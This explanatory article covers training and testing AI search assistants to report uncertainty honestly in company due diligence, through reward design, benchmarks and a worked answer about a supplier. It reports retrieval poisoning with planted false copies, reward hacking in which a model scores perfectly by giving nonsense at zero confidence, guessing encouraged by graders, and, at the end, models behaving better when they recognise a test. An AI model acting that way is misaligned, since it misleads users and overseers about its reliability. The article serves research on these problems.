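Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude. When announcing it, Anthropic described high standards of honesty as part of a broader aim for Claude to be a good and wise agent that shows judgement in real decisions. This approach can cover cases nobody foresaw, such as a petition against a company whose register entry looks healthy. OpenAI's 2025 instructions are easier to test, because a grader can check whether a model warned the user about something that should have changed their decision.

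OpenAI's 2025 section on uncertainty has two gaps for due diligence. Its list of causes of uncertainty includes outdated information and unpredictable events but not conflicting sources. It also doesn't discuss how to weigh a false accusation against a missed warning, although the document elsewhere lists damaging, inaccurate information about a person as a kind of harm. OpenAI acknowledged in the document that its models did not yet fully follow it.

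### The finished answer

Harrow Vale's customer asked whether the company is solvent and whether Anna Reid is still a director. A good answer would be:

> I can't confirm that Harrow Vale Components Ltd is solvent, and I wouldn't pay the £40,000 deposit yet. A creditor has asked a court to wind the company up, according to a gazette notice of 2 December. I found no decision, and the hearing is unlikely before 11 December. The company may dispute the debt, but if the court orders it to close, you could lose most or all of your deposit. Its latest accounts, which are unaudited, showed net assets of £1.2 million in March 2025, but they don't show whether it can pay its bills now. I also can't tell whether Anna Reid is still a director. The company register lists her, but according to a trade article of 20 November, she left on 30 October. She may have left a job but stayed on the board. Before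 paying, I'd ask the company for recent management accounts, bank statements, and proof that the creditor has withdrawn the petition or the court has dismissed it, or offer to pay on delivery. I checked the company register and the gazette on 6 December 2026 for company number 00000000, which should match the number on Harrow Vale's order form. I didn't search the register of court judgments, which charges a fee.

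Each part has a purpose:

| Clause | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| "I can't confirm that Harrow Vale Components Ltd is solvent" | Answers the main question first. The assistant abstains because no record it found shows whether the company can pay its debts. |
| "I wouldn't pay the £40,000 deposit yet" | Turns the doubt into advice. The evidence falls far short of the 91% certainty needed to call the payment safe. |
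| "A creditor has asked a court to wind the company up" | Gives the warning without accusing the company of insolvency. |
| "according to a gazette notice of 2 December" | Names and dates the source. In the real answer, these words would link to the notice. |
| "I found no decision, and the hearing is unlikely before 11 December" | Reports an empty search, explains it and tells the buyer when to look again. |
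| "The company may dispute the debt" | Treats the company fairly, since the court has not ruled. |
| "if the court orders it to close, you could lose most or all of your deposit" | Explains why the petition matters to this buyer. |
| "Its latest accounts, which are unaudited, showed net assets of £1.2 million in March 2025" | Keeps the figure's date and the lack of an audit beside it. |
| "They don't show whether it can pay its bills now" | Blocks the false conclusion in the poor answer. |
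| "I also can't tell whether Anna Reid is still a director" | Answers the other question separately, because it depends on different evidence. |
| "The company register lists her, but a trade article of 20 November says she left on 30 October" | Shows that the doubt comes from a conflict, with one source on each side. |
| "That could mean she left a job but stayed on the board" | Gives a way in which both sources could be right. |
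| "ask the company for proof that the creditor has withdrawn the petition or the court has dismissed it" | Names evidence that would remove the immediate threat. |
| "Ask for recent management accounts and bank statements too" | Covers solvency itself, because the company could settle with this creditor and still owe others. |
| "or offer to pay on delivery" | Gives the buyer a way to go ahead without risking the deposit. |
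| "I checked the company register and the gazette on 6 December 2026" | Gives the retrieval date and the scope of the search. |
| "company number 00000000, which should match the number on Harrow Vale's order form" | Lets the buyer catch a match to the wrong company. |
| "I didn't search the register of court judgments, which charges a fee" | Names a gap that the buyer can pay to fill. |

The answer leaves out the three data sites, which only repeat the register, and the company's "active" status, which a buyer could mistake for good news. It also gives no percentage chance that the company is solvent, because the records don't support a sound estimate.

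## Training an assistant to do this

To give Harrow Vale's customer the good answer, an assistant has to keep searching after it finds Anna Reid in the register, discount the three copies, and admit that the evidence on her is inconclusive. The usual way of training search-augmented assistants doesn't reward any of these steps.

That method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The simplest grader compares each answer with the known answer and gives 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise.

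### Why the usual reward teaches guessing

Under that grading, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, which is more than abstaining does. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response to a right-or-wrong grader, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know". Searching does not remove the problem, because guessing still scores better on average than abstaining when the search fails.

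Kalai and colleagues also explain why models are prone to errors about obscure facts even before this stage of training. If 20% of the facts of some kind appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of such facts wrong. Much of the web's information about a small private company probably appears only once in that data.

The paper's later version in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), shows the effect on real scores. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question on a test of obscure facts and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question. In a test on four leading models, they instead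 stated an equivalent reward for abstaining, worth 75% or 90% of a right answer. Under the matching penalties of three and nine points per error, all four models scored below zero, the score they would have received for answering "I don't know" every time.

Ordinary question sets have a second flaw. In a clean collection, a page that states an answer is usually right, so a model gains nothing by looking further. Yang and colleagues measured the effect in Search-R1, a search agent trained on such question sets. It ran about 2.5 searches per question on a clean collection, but only 1.9 after they added eight copies of a claim. The number was almost the same whether the claim was true or false. *DoGBench* (2026) cites SeekBench, a study in which agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

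### EchoSpec

Yang and colleagues designed a training method, EchoSpec, to correct both flaws. They first measured how much harm the flaws did, using questions that need two or more Wikipedia articles to answer. Eight reworded copies of a false claim overturned 58% to 73% of the answers that models had previously got right, even though the primary passage was still in the collection. The models had got at most about a third of the questions right to begin with.

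Most of the errors occurred because the models never found the primary passage. They followed the eight copies 70% to 85% of the time when they missed it, compared with 25% to 34% when they retrieved it. The copies filled the top search results, and the models didn't search further.

Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to match known answers also cut its abstentions on questions with deleted evidence from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 training steps. But much of the untrained model's abstention was indiscriminate, since having the evidence lowered the abstention rate by at most about 10 percentage points in any model tested.

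EchoSpec trains on the same questions in altered collections, where the right response is known in advance:

| Change to the collection | Right response |
|---|---|
| Add paraphrases of the primary passage | The same answer |
| Add copies of a false claim | The same answer |
| Add copies of the true claim | The same answer |
| Rewrite the primary passage to give a different answer | The new answer |
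| Delete the primary passage and any related passage that gives the answer | Abstain |

The true and false copies have identical wording apart from the answer, so a model has to find the primary passage. It can't learn to treat a claim as false because it has many copies or is written in a certain style.

Small models rarely search past the copies, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes shows. EchoSpec therefore starts with a warm-up stage in which the model imitates good searches by a larger model. The larger model had a hidden note listing the articles that led to the answer. Yang and colleagues kept a run only if it ended correctly after finding the primary passage, or abstained after at least three searches when the passage was gone. They also rejected runs that mentioned the note or searched for a listed article before any retrieved page had named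 it. They then removed the note from the remaining 3,582 examples.

One test question shows the intended behaviour. It asks when the man who employed the architect William Flannery entered publishing, and eight planted pages give the wrong year, 1890. Search-R1 read three of them and answered 1890. The EchoSpec model found in the article about Flannery that he had worked for William Randolph Hearst, then searched for Hearst and found the right year, 1887.

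### The reward, and how dividing it cancels the penalty

After the warm-up, the model practises with these rewards:

- 1 point for a right answer when it has retrieved the primary passage, or for abstaining when the evidence is gone
- 0.25 for a right answer without the primary passage
- 0 for abstaining when the answer was available
- −0.1 for anything else

The model gets a bonus of up to 0.45 for finding the primary passage and the articles that lead to it. It gets this bonus whether it then answers or abstains, so the bonus doesn't affect that choice.

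The penalty is far too small for due diligence. By the L/(1 + L) rule, a model that has the primary passage should answer whenever it is more than 9% sure, while Harrow Vale's customer needed it to be 91% sure. But a larger penalty reduces accuracy. In runs without the warm-up, raising the penalty from 0 to 0.2 increased abstention from 31% to 45% when the evidence had been deleted, but reduced accuracy on the clean collection from 24.7% to 20.9%.

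A common training algorithm, GRPO, would make the size of the penalty almost irrelevant. It compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a model attempts a question six times, abstaining three times and answering wrongly three times. With a penalty of 0.1, the average is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05:

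abstaining: (0 + 0.05) ÷ 0.05 = +1

wrong answer: (−0.1 + 0.05) ÷ 0.05 = −1

With a penalty of 10, the average is −5 and the standard deviation is 5, so the results are again +1 and −1, even though the penalty is a hundred times larger.

The division also makes small penalties too strong. When Yang and colleagues kept it and set the penalty at 0.1, the model was abstaining on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. They fix this by subtracting the average and skipping the division.

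### What EchoSpec achieved

With eight false copies in the collection, the models followed the false claim about half as often as before training. The rate fell from 62.5% to 30.4% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 58.8% to 28.9% for the 7-billion-parameter version, and from 70.0% to 30.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Both training stages mattered, since the 7-billion Qwen model reached only 47% with the warm-up alone and 69% with a similar reward and no warm-up.

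A failure rate of 29% to 31% is still high, and it could be worse on the open web, where copies come from many different writers. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed 19% of the time when the model that wrote the training copies also wrote the test copies, and 39% of the time when an unfamiliar model wrote the test copies.

After training, the same Qwen model also abstained on only 38% of questions with deleted evidence, down from 49% before. It had become somewhat more selective, abstaining on 28% of questions when the evidence was present. Llama learned the distinction better, abstaining on 53% of questions when the evidence was deleted and 25% when it was present.

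These models are very small by current standards, and they searched only Wikipedia. Size alone may not solve the problem, since an untrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model followed eight copies about as often as the 7-billion-parameter one. But leading assistants are much larger, and some already discount copies well when given the citations.

### Three other ways to reward doubt

Three other papers change the reward but not the document collection. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained search agents to abstain on questions they tend to get wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trained models to meet an accuracy target stated in the prompt. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards for models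 that state their confidence beside each answer.

| Method | What it rewards | Cost in answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Right answers, and abstaining on questions the model usually gets wrong | Abstentions rose from 1.2% to 19.2%, and right answers fell from 55.2% to 52.9% of all questions |
| He and colleagues | Right answers, with a penalty for errors that grows with the target | With a 90% target, the model abstained on about 49% of questions, compared with 19% at a 10% target |
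| Tan and colleagues | Right answers, and confidence that matches accuracy | Usually little with a sound formula, nearly everything with a bad one |

Zhang and colleagues' method seems to make a good trade-off. By their averages, the model gave 23 fewer right answers per 1,000 questions and about 157 fewer wrong ones. The method first estimates p, how often the model gets a question right, and then sets the basic reward for abstaining at 1 − p^0.2. That reward is 0.02 points on a question the model gets right 90% of the time, and 0.21 on one it gets right 30% of the time. The method adjusts the reward if the model starts to abstain too often or too rarely.

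A fixed reward for abstaining was much less reliable. Without a warm-up, a reward of just 0.05 led the model to abstain on 99.9% of questions. The division described above is probably part of the reason, because it makes 0.05 count as much as a full point in a group with no right answers.

Yang and colleagues tested the released version of this agent and found that it never abstained when the evidence had been deleted. On ordinary question sets it abstained at most about 1% of the time, far below the 19.2% that Zhang and colleagues report, so the two set-ups must have differed in some important way. A developer can't assume that abstention learned in one system will carry over to another. The reward also doesn't depend on the stakes, so a buyer with £40,000 at risk and a curious student would get the same answer.

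Confidence targets could solve that problem, because the buyer's assistant could use a 91% target and the student's a 50% target. An earlier attempt failed, with models behaving the same way whatever the target. He and colleagues trace the failure partly to the same division. The penalty also grows without limit as the target rises, from 9 points at 90% to 99 at 99%, which makes training unstable. They skip the division and gradually scale down the rewards for high targets during training.

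Their 4-billion-parameter model responded to the accuracy target but did not always meet it. With a target of 90%, about 81% of its answers were right. Obscure facts were much harder. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of such facts, a 30-billion-parameter model was right 8% of the time when it had to answer everything. Across targets from 0% to 90%, its accuracy fell short by an average of 37 percentage points, roughly what would happen if 8% of its answers were right at every target. Its overall score suggests that it abstained more often, but the answers it gave were hardly more accurate. Small companies are similarly obscure, but an assistant that can check the company register has more to go on than these models, which had to rely on memory.

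Tan and colleagues show how a reward for calibration can backfire. If the reward is only the Brier score, a model can answer nonsense, state a confidence of zero and score perfectly. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way got fewer than one question in 1,000 right. Adding a point for right answers helps, but the balance matters. Suppose a right answer given with confidence c earns 1 − k(1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −kc². A model that honestly states its chance of being right, p, then earns on average:

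p − kp(1 − p)

When k is 1, this equals p², so trying is always worthwhile. When k is 2, it equals p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%, so the model scores higher by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. On hard questions from a set with some source documents removed, accuracy was 21% with no reward for calibration, 20% with k at 1 and 10% with k at 2. Some models trained on such flawed rewards just wrote "Unknown".

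Rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence produced less overconfident models. But the most cautious of them cut accuracy on the easier problems in one maths set from 53% to 33%. With any of these rewards, the developer still needs a rule that turns a stated confidence into a decision to answer or abstain.

### A proposal: training on archived registers

None of these methods used company records. The design below adapts them to due diligence. It is a proposal and remains untested.

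A register's history supplies many of the answers a developer needs to train and test an assistant. When a company reports a director's departure, the entry shows both when the director left and when the company reported it. With dated copies of the register, the developer can ask the assistant about a day between those two dates, when the register still listed the director, and know that the director had already left.

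Suppose Harrow Vale reports on 15 January 2027 that Reid left the board on 30 October. The developer can then ask "Is Anna Reid a director?" as of four dates:

| Date of question | What the assistant can find | Right behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2026 | The register lists her | Say that the register lists her |
| 10 November 2026 | The register lists her | Say that the register lists her |
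| 6 December 2026 | The register lists her, and an article says she left | Report both and leave the question open |
| 20 January 2027 | The register records her departure | Say that she left on 30 October |

On 10 November she has already left, but the assistant sees what it saw on 20 October, so the grader should expect the same answer. It should reward "the register lists her", which is true on both dates, over "she is a director", which is false on 10 November. On 6 December, a flat statement that she had left would turn out to be right, but it should still receive only part of the reward, as a right answer without the primary passage does in EchoSpec.

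The developer can then add complications, each with a matched case that needs a different response:

| Complication | Right behaviour | Matched case |
|---|---|---|
| Late update: an article reports a change before the company does | Date both sources and say if the filing deadline has passed | The article is about another job, and the director stays |
| Namesake: the search also returns another firm's insolvency notice | Exclude it because the company number differs | The number matches, and the notice counts |
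| Copied pages: five data sites repeat the register | Give the same answer with the same confidence | One site adds evidence of its own |
| Missing record: the developer removes the filing that settles the matter | Name the searches and say that they don't settle it | The filing is there, and the assistant answers plainly |

The matched cases serve the same purpose as EchoSpec's true copies. Without them, a model could get a perfect score by trusting every article or by abstaining whenever a record seemed to be missing.

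Adding questions with missing records is unlikely to be enough. When 30% of Zhang and colleagues' training questions were unanswerable, a model without a warm-up abstained on 52% of test questions, and one with a warm-up abstained on only 2%. The developer should therefore begin with worked examples of good searches, including some that end in abstention. In the next stage, the developer should include in each question what the user could lose, much as He and colleagues include a target, with separate penalties for a false accusation and a missed warning. The training algorithm should not divide rewards by the group's spread.

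The developer should replace real names and company numbers with invented ones, using the same replacement for each throughout the records. This protects the people involved and stops the model from answering from memory.

The answer key would have errors and gaps. A later filing can be false or give the wrong date. Some companies never report a departure, so the training set would contain too few of the worst-kept records. Old news articles are harder to collect than old filings. If the developer uses language models to write substitutes, it should use several, because EchoSpec did much worse on copies from an unfamiliar writer.

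### Training or system design

Some of this needs no training. A tool can attach an event date, a filing date and, where known, an end date to every record. The large models that Ahmed and colleagues tested almost always stopped relying on expired documents once they were given an explicit end date. A separate provenance step can group copies and pass a verdict to the model that writes the answer, which worked for Jiao and colleagues without retraining that model. A developer who builds on another company's model and can't retrain it has only these options. But the assistant will follow a wrong date or verdict as readily as a correct one.

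Yang and colleagues compared training against TrustRAG, a filter that removes clusters of suspiciously similar pages before the model reads them. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with eight false copies in the collection.

| Set-up | Previously right answers overturned | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 58.8% | 5.5% |
| Filter | 22.8% | 9.4% |
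| EchoSpec training | 28.9% | 16.7% |
| Both | 12.8% | 19.0% |

Training was worse than the filter at stopping the false claim but better at finding the truth, because a filter can't retrieve a page the model never searched for. The filter also removed genuine evidence when several pages repeated it. Simpler measures barely helped. A prompt telling the model to be careful left the rate at 61%, and removing near-identical pages left it at 63%.

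Forcing an agent to search more does not fully replace training either. When Yang and colleagues made Search-R1 search at least three times, the copies still overturned 55.5% of its previously right answers. Untrained agents often used the extra searches to look up the false answer. In one case, the planted pages credited a song to the wrong member of a band. Search-R1 searched for that musician, confirmed that he wrote songs for the band's singer, and gave his name as the answer.

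Rules can handle more of the work in due diligence because the important sources are known in advance. For Harrow Vale, ordinary software could compare company numbers, attach dates, group the three data sites with the register, and search the gazette whenever a user asks about solvency. Training is more useful for judgements that are hard to write as rules, such as whether "left" in the trade article means that Reid left the board, or whether another search is worth making. A developer should probably build the software first, because it is easier to check and correct. If the law changed the 14-day deadline for reporting a director's departure, the developer could update one number, while a model that had learned the old deadline might need retraining.

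## Testing whether an assistant does this

A test of the assistant needs to do more than count correct statements. In the poor answer about Harrow Vale, most statements matched an official source, but the buyer could still have lost £40,000.

### DelistBench

*DELISTBENCH* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a task much like due diligence. Each of its 1,200 records names a company, one of its securities and a stock exchange. The model has to say whether anyone had formally announced by 31 December 2020 that the security would leave the exchange and, if so, when and why. A formal decision counts, but a warning or a trading suspension does not.

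The records form three groups of 400:

- Group A: the announcement came by the cutoff date
- Group B: the announcement came only after the cutoff
- Group C: the annotators found no announcement up to 6 August 2026

The right answer to the questions in groups B and C is "no". Group B tests whether models that know about a later delisting, or find it, wrongly apply it to an earlier date. Five models answered every question without web access and then with it. Each cell in the table gives the two results in that order.

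| Model | Status right | Real events found (A) | False alarms, later event (B) | False alarms, no event (C) | Exact date (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 94.6% → 97.3% | 92.5% → 92.8% | 6.8% → 0.8% | 2.0% → 0.0% | 14.5% → 46.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.2% → 94.9% | 33.5% → 86.5% | 9.2% → 0.8% | 0.8% → 0.0% | 0.2% → 39.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.9% → 94.7% | 89.8% → 85.0% | 25.0% → 0.8% | 15.0% → 0.0% | 5.0% → 39.5% |
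| GPT-5.6 Luna | 81.6% → 93.8% | 79.0% → 83.0% | 18.5% → 1.0% | 12.8% → 0.5% | 3.0% → 38.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 85.4% → 92.0% | 67.5% → 84.2% | 5.8% → 7.8% | 3.2% → 0.5% | 5.2% → 36.5% |

Even the best system, which got the status right 97.3% of the time, gave the exact date for only 46.0% of real events. Many pages will mention that a company left an exchange, but the first formal announcement may appear in a single notice, and its date is easy to confuse with the last day of trading. Some dates marked wrong may be right, since the answer key uses the earliest announcement the annotators found. But accepting dates up to a week before or after the one in the key raised the best score only to 58.2%.

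Without web access, every model raised more false alarms in group B than in group C, probably because knowledge of later events misled them. Search almost eliminated this error for four models. Flash-Lite improved on group C but got worse on group B, which suggests it found the later delisting and ignored the cutoff. An assistant could make the same mistake if a user asked whether a supplier was already insolvent when it signed a contract last year.

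Yao and colleagues also give an overall score, which for real events requires the right status, the right broad reason and a date within a week. The best system scored 81.5%, but a program that always answers "no" would score 66.7%, higher than four of the five models scored without web access. On real events alone, the best system met all three conditions only 45.2% of the time.

### Evidence and human review

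The researchers also checked whether the systems' evidence supported their answers. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, audited what the five web-enabled systems had submitted for 150 records. Of the evidence packages for "yes" answers, 52.8% passed, 7.9% failed, and Codex could not assess the other 39.3%. Of the packages for "no" answers, 88.3% passed, but the rule was easier because a "no" with no evidence counted as a pass.

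Gemini 3.6 Flash was the most accurate system but had some of the weakest evidence. Only 40.8% of its "yes" packages passed, compared with 72.1% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the system whose answers are harder to check.

Yao and colleagues then tried sending doubtful answers to people. A simple statistical model estimated how likely each answer was to be wrong from signs such as stated confidence, the number of citations and the response time. They used 300 records to set a threshold for accepting answers, so that at most 5% of the accepted answers were wrong, and tested it on another 300.

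For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the method accepted 218 answers and sent 82 to review. Eight of the accepted answers (3.7%) were wrong in some respect. All eight were among the 18 accepted answers about real delistings, an error rate of 44%. The method was therefore good at clearing companies where nothing had happened but unreliable for those that had been delisted. The researchers sensibly recommend that people check every "yes". The threshold is no guarantee either, since GPT-5.6 Luna's accepted answers were wrong 6.8% of the time.

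### Why base rates matter

A third of DelistBench's records are real events, which is far more than a user would meet in practice. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 companies have the event. The best system found 92.8% of real events and raised false alarms on three of the 800 other records, or about 0.4%. The paper does not work out what these rates would mean for such a population, but the calculation is short:

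real events reported: 100 × 0.928 ≈ 93

false alarms: 9,900 × 0.004 ≈ 40

precision: 93 ÷ (93 + 40) ≈ 70%

Precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, was 99.2% on the benchmark. The system is no worse now, but healthy companies outnumber the others by 99 to 1, so even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms. If "yes" meant "this company is insolvent", the assistant would wrongly call about 40 healthy companies insolvent.

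The 70% precision figure is rough, because three errors in 800 records are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.1%, which would put precision between 92% and 46%. All three errors came from group B, which has no equivalent in questions about today because the later event hasn't happened yet. Precision on current questions may therefore be higher, but the 400 error-free records in group C are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.7%.

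People also have a smaller share of records to review when real events are rare. In the routing test, 77 of the 95 real events and five of the 205 other records went to review, which is 27% of the benchmark. At the same rates, people would have to review about 3% of the 10,000 companies.

### Other tests of filings and company research

DelistBench tells the model which event to look for, but Harrow Vale's customer never mentioned a winding-up petition, so the assistant had to think of looking for one. *FilingLoop* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Before a company sells shares to the public in the US, SEC staff read its documents and write to it about anything missing or unclear. The researchers rebuilt 380 review rounds, nearly all from reviews of this kind, and hid the staff's comments. The models had to find the problems themselves and then correct the documents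 as the company's lawyers would.

The best set-up, GPT-6.1 Sol with guidance drawn from earlier cases, met 27.96% of 6,099 requirements. Of the requirements it missed, 87.6% belonged to problems it never raised. It finished almost every task but got only 5% completely right, so a finished report doesn't show that the assistant looked for the right things.

An assistant can also find the right line in a document and still report the wrong figure. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten small open models on figures from 90 US company filings. Each model had to quote the passage containing the figure, and software checked that the quotation was genuine. Between 16 and 167 answers per 1,000, depending on the model and set-up, passed every check but gave a wrong figure. In the basic set-up, 57% of these errors were in the scale or unit, such as thousands instead of millions, and 30% came from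 the wrong period or column. Telling a model to try again after a failed check never reduced such errors, and for four models it significantly increased them. On some retries, the model found a line that contained the wrong number.

Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *BIGFINANCEBENCH*, graded the intermediate steps as well as the answer. Finance professionals wrote 928 research tasks and gave points for each step, such as choosing the right year or making the right accounting adjustment. The best of ten agents earned 58.8% of the points.

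*Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (Capozzi and Helbing, 2026) reports the test closest to a company register. It compared ways of searching notices from Switzerland's official gazette, using 60 hand-checked questions. Searching the notices as plain text gave an average correctness score of at most 0.26 out of 1. The score was 0.83 when software had first linked the notices to companies and people. The test is small, but the large gap supports building the linking software before training the model.

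### Which models these tests cover

Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) has the widest coverage, with 81 models answering analysts' questions about listed companies. As of 29 October, Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.4%. Some of DelistBench's models can also be roughly compared with their successors in the table. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 61.4%, up from 56.3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but GPT-6 Luna scored 49.9%, down from 55.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Newer models therefore may not all do better on DelistBench.

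The page also seems to contain a stale record. It gives the best score for completely correct answers as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another. *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a page by the software vendor AllMind, lists 50.88% as the score of the model that led on 19 August, so somebody probably updated one sentence but not the other.

| Test | Models covered | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
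| DelistBench, Yao and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna, two DeepSeek V4 and two Gemini 3 models | The paper has no Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model |
| FilingLoop, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Already fairly recent, but no Claude Fable model or GPT-6.2 |
| Filing-Evidence, Nandula | Ten open models of 7 to 21 billion parameters | No large commercial models |
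| BigFinanceBench, Wang and colleagues | Ten agents | 28 models by 3 August, with a best score of 67.1%, according to AllMind |
| Finance Agent v2, Vals AI | 81, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed to new models; version 2.1 has replaced it |

The table has no results for Claude Fable 5.2. Vals AI's *The Public Standard for Real-World AI Benchmarks* (2026) ranks it first on the company's combined index, with 71.31%, but that index covers other fields as well as finance.

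### A test protocol

None of these tests shows whether an assistant allows for registry lag, rules out a namesake and tells the buyer about a real conflict. CONFLICTS covers disagreements on general questions, and LaunderBench covers copied claims about invented subjects. A due-diligence test would have to combine disagreements and copied claims with company records. Nobody has yet tried the design proposed below.

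On one day, the developer saves the register, the gazette, the sanctions lists and the relevant news pages, and the assistant searches only this snapshot. Live search lets in later information even with a date filter, though it would be easier to use. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on about 390 forecasting questions. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page revealed major later information. Some sites had updated old pages, some showed new headlines beside old articles, and some carried wrong dates. A complete timeline could also reveal that an event hadn't happened by not mentioning it.

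Pages that leaked strong hints or the answer made a model look much better at forecasting than it was. Its Brier score was 0.11 with those pages. With clean pages it was 0.24, barely better than saying 50% every time.

The search software also needs to be frozen at the past date being tested. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) describes a retrieval system that found 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points more of the relevant material when its memory included later activity. DelistBench used today's web for questions about 2020, so its scores measure how well models reconstruct the past, not how soon they would notice a delisting announced this week.

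Each question has the same date as the snapshot, which should fall after the model's training cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that a model trained on later text can learn an outcome indirectly, even if it never saw the question. The developer then waits, perhaps six months, for late filings to show what was true on the snapshot date.

The test can reuse the namesakes, copied pages and missing records from the training design, along with their matched cases, provided the model has not trained on those companies. It also needs pairs in which a trade article contradicts the register in one case and agrees with it in the other.

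The assistant should pass a pair only if it handles both cases correctly. An assistant that warns of a conflict every time would get half of the conflict cases right but pass none of the pairs.

A test should include many clean cases, which are ordinary companies with no petition against them. If an assistant raises no false alarms in n clean cases, its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases. They are easy to collect because most companies on a register qualify, and software can grade the answers.

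**Tests should cover both missing and available records.** In *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), "not available" is the right answer when a company has not disclosed a figure. Tests shouldn't reward only that answer, because one of Nandula's models correctly said "not found" for all 125 missing figures but got only 42.3% of the available ones right. *PRIME* (2026) is a better model for due diligence because its benchmark withholds some of the evidence and counts both unsupported conclusions and missed ones.

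### Two assistants with the same accuracy

Suppose two assistants, X and Y, take a test of 100 pairs of cases. In each pair, one case has a real conflict and the other has none.

| Score | What it counts | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Main statement matches the answer key | 80% | 80% |
| Dates | Gives the right event date for the record it relies on | 40% | 85% |
| Citation support | Citations that support their statements | 70% | 92% |
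| Conflicts disclosed | Real conflicts the answer mentions | 10% | 90% |
| Needless hedging | Doubt added where the records agree (lower is better) | 1% | 12% |

X and Y tie on accuracy. X usually picks the right side of a conflict but seldom tells the user there is another. If asked about Anna Reid, X would probably name her as a director and leave out the article, while Y would mention both.

Y is the better choice for someone about to pay £40,000, but its 12% rate of needless hedging is a bigger problem than it looks. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 real questions involve a conflict. X would leave out 45 of those conflicts, and Y would leave out five. But Y would also add needless doubt to 114 of the other 950 answers, so only 45 of its 159 warnings, or 28%, would be about a real conflict. A developer who averaged the five scores into one would miss this base-rate problem.

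### Errors in the answer key

A test can't measure accuracy more precisely than its answer key allows. If two official sources name different parent companies for 18.5% of suppliers, as they did in Gupta's sample, an assistant that reads one source perfectly will score at most 81.5% against a key built from the other.

The questions can also be at fault. Nandula had an AI assistant check samples of 100 of his questions. The first three samples scored 87, 76 and 96 because some questions were badly worded, and after each one Nandula revised the program that wrote them. The final sample passed with 98, but Nandula then found 30 questions whose page did not state the units, so a model could lose marks for not knowing them.

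Generating companies with code avoids most of this. *Era by Eon* (2026) generates its benchmark companies this way, so the right answer is always known, and it drops any question whose answer is doubtful. That works for testing whether an assistant follows a rule, such as comparing company numbers. In a test of due diligence as a whole, dropping doubtful questions would remove the cases that matter most, such as the question about Reid. The developer should keep such cases in a separate set where the right response is to say that the records don't settle the matter.

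### Automated judges

Software can grade dates, company numbers and figures, but deciding whether a caveat was needless takes judgement. Most developers will use a language model for this, because thousands of answers are too many for people to read. Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) warn that unvalidated model judges may reward answers that are long, imitate the marking scheme or sound confident, and confident wording is the fault a due-diligence test most needs to catch.

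Existing tests vary in how well they guard against this. Yao and colleagues had two analysts rate 200 of the evidence packages, and the analysts agreed with Codex on 78.0% of them. Most disagreements were about whether anyone could assess the evidence. When the analysts and Codex both gave a verdict, they agreed 89.4% of the time. FilingLoop relies on one grading model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which also powers its best-scoring set-up, and did not measure how often people would agree with that model's grades.

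Small judging errors do the most damage to rare faults. Suppose a judge is wrong about needless hedging 10% of the time in each direction. X's true rate of 1% would then appear as:

(0.01 × 0.9) + (0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 11%

Y's 12% would appear as about 20%, and a twelvefold difference between the assistants would look less than twofold. The developer should therefore have people grade a random sample, use it to estimate the judge's error rates, and correct the scores. The judge should also come from a different developer than the assistant, in case models give higher scores to answers like their own.

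### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models can tell tests from real use much better than chance. An assistant could therefore search the gazette and date every record during a test, but take the first register entry it finds when a real buyer asks.

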